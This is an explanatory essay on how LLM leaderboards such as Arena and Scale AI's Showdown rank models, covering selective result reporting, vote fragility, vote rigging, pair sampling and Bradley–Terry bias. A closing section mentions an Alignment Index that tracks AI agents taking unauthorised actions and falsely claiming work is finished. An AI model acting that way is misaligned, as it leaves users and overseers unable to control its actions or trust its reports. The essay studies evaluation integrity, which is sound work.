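Arena replied that it invited every developer to submit models for testing, and that a developer who submitted fewer than another was not being treated unfairly. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem. A small laboratory with only one model doesn't benefit from being allowed to submit more, and picking the highest of several scores inflates the result through luck, even when every developer is allowed to do it.

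Arena's later rule deals with the luck more directly. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model that it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. The new votes remove the advantage of a lucky draw and ensure that the score describes a model people can use, but they don't remove the advantage of having tuned a model to Arena's voters.

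Meta advertised an Arena result for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the version Meta released did not have this tuning and ranked lower.

Scale AI's rules for Showdown address several of these complaints. The company ranks only publicly available models, announces removals at least 30 days ahead and doesn't share the votes behind the ranking with outside parties.

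### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. In one set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed the top-ranked model.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, which accidental errors would rarely hit, and the two leading models must have been almost level to begin with. Overlapping intervals would also have shown that their order was uncertain. The percentage of all votes removed is also a poor measure of fragility, because most votes don't involve the leader. In November 2026, removing about 85 of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins would have erased its 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon. Those wins were 2% of the votes involving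 Carbon, but less than 0.001% of all votes in the ranking.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious worry, because a cheat can choose which votes to cast. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This should catch clumsy attempts, but a cheat who votes honestly most of the time would be harder to find.

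### Choosing which pairs to compare

A leaderboard with a limited number of votes has to decide where to spend them. Showdown favours the pair for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. If a pair has *n* votes and the variance of a single vote is *v*, Scale AI samples it in proportion to

√(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n* + 1)),

which is the expected fall in the standard error of the pair's win rate. For two evenly matched pairs, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. With equal numbers of votes, a pair that splits 90% to 10% is only 60% as likely to come up as an even one, because its result is more predictable.

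Showdown can't follow this rule exactly, because one answer always comes from the model the user is already chatting with. It draws a pool of model pairs to compare and waits until a user is chatting with one of the models in a pair. The user may skip the comparison, but only before seeing either answer. The winning answer then becomes part of the conversation.

Uneven sampling can change the ranking if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, whereas if the model is correct, it only makes the scores less precise. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. If a site collects 1,000 votes on A against B, 1,000 on B against C, but only 100 on C against A, an unweighted fit puts A about 90 points above B and 180 above C. It predicts that A will beat C 74% of the time, but A actually wins only 33% of the votes against C. With equal numbers of votes for each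 pair, all three scores would be the same.

Chiang and colleagues guard against this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely shows, so that every pair counts equally. Even with these weights, a reader could not tell from the three equal scores that C beats A.

### Ranking without the Bradley–Terry model

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid assuming that one score per model explains all the results. They first define what the ranking should measure, based on how likely people are to prefer one model to another. One option is a model's average win rate against all the others. In the cycle this is 50% for A, B and C, even if the site samples some pairs much more often than others. Another option is the share of time a user would spend with each model if they kept switching to models that people tend to prefer.

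The method then has three steps:

1. A machine-learning program, or a model judge, predicts for each prompt how people would vote on every pair.
2. The researchers calculate the chosen score from these predictions.
3. They use the real votes to correct the score for the predictor's errors, and calculate a confidence interval.

The correction resembles using a human sample to adjust a model judge's win rate. A biased judge makes the result less precise but doesn't necessarily make the interval wrong. The method still assumes that every pair had some chance of appearing for every kind of prompt, and that whether a vote is missing doesn't depend on what the vote would have been. The second assumption may fail on a public site if people tend to leave without voting when both answers are equally good.

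Frauen and colleagues rightly don't claim that one definition is best for every purpose. An average win rate depends on which models are in the ranking, so a company could raise its own average by adding several weak opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, extra opponents make the scores more precise but don't favour anyone. I would keep Bradley–Terry as the default and publish the table of pairwise win rates beside it, so readers can see where the scores fit badly.

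### From votes on answers to signals from tasks

Arena is now a business as well as a research project. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and that it reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. Some of its customers therefore have models in its rankings. This makes public rules on private testing and sampling more important, though it doesn't show that any ranking is biased.

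Arena is also relying less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, has models carry out tasks and ranks them by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that work is finished.

These signals can mislead too. Arena's "steerability" score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and a correct first answer earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to judge every turn.

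The agent ranking separates the leading models much more clearly than the chat ranking does. In the week Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh for text, it led the agent ranking with a net improvement score of 27.4% (±3.0 points), while the runner-up scored 19.1%, according to IT之家.
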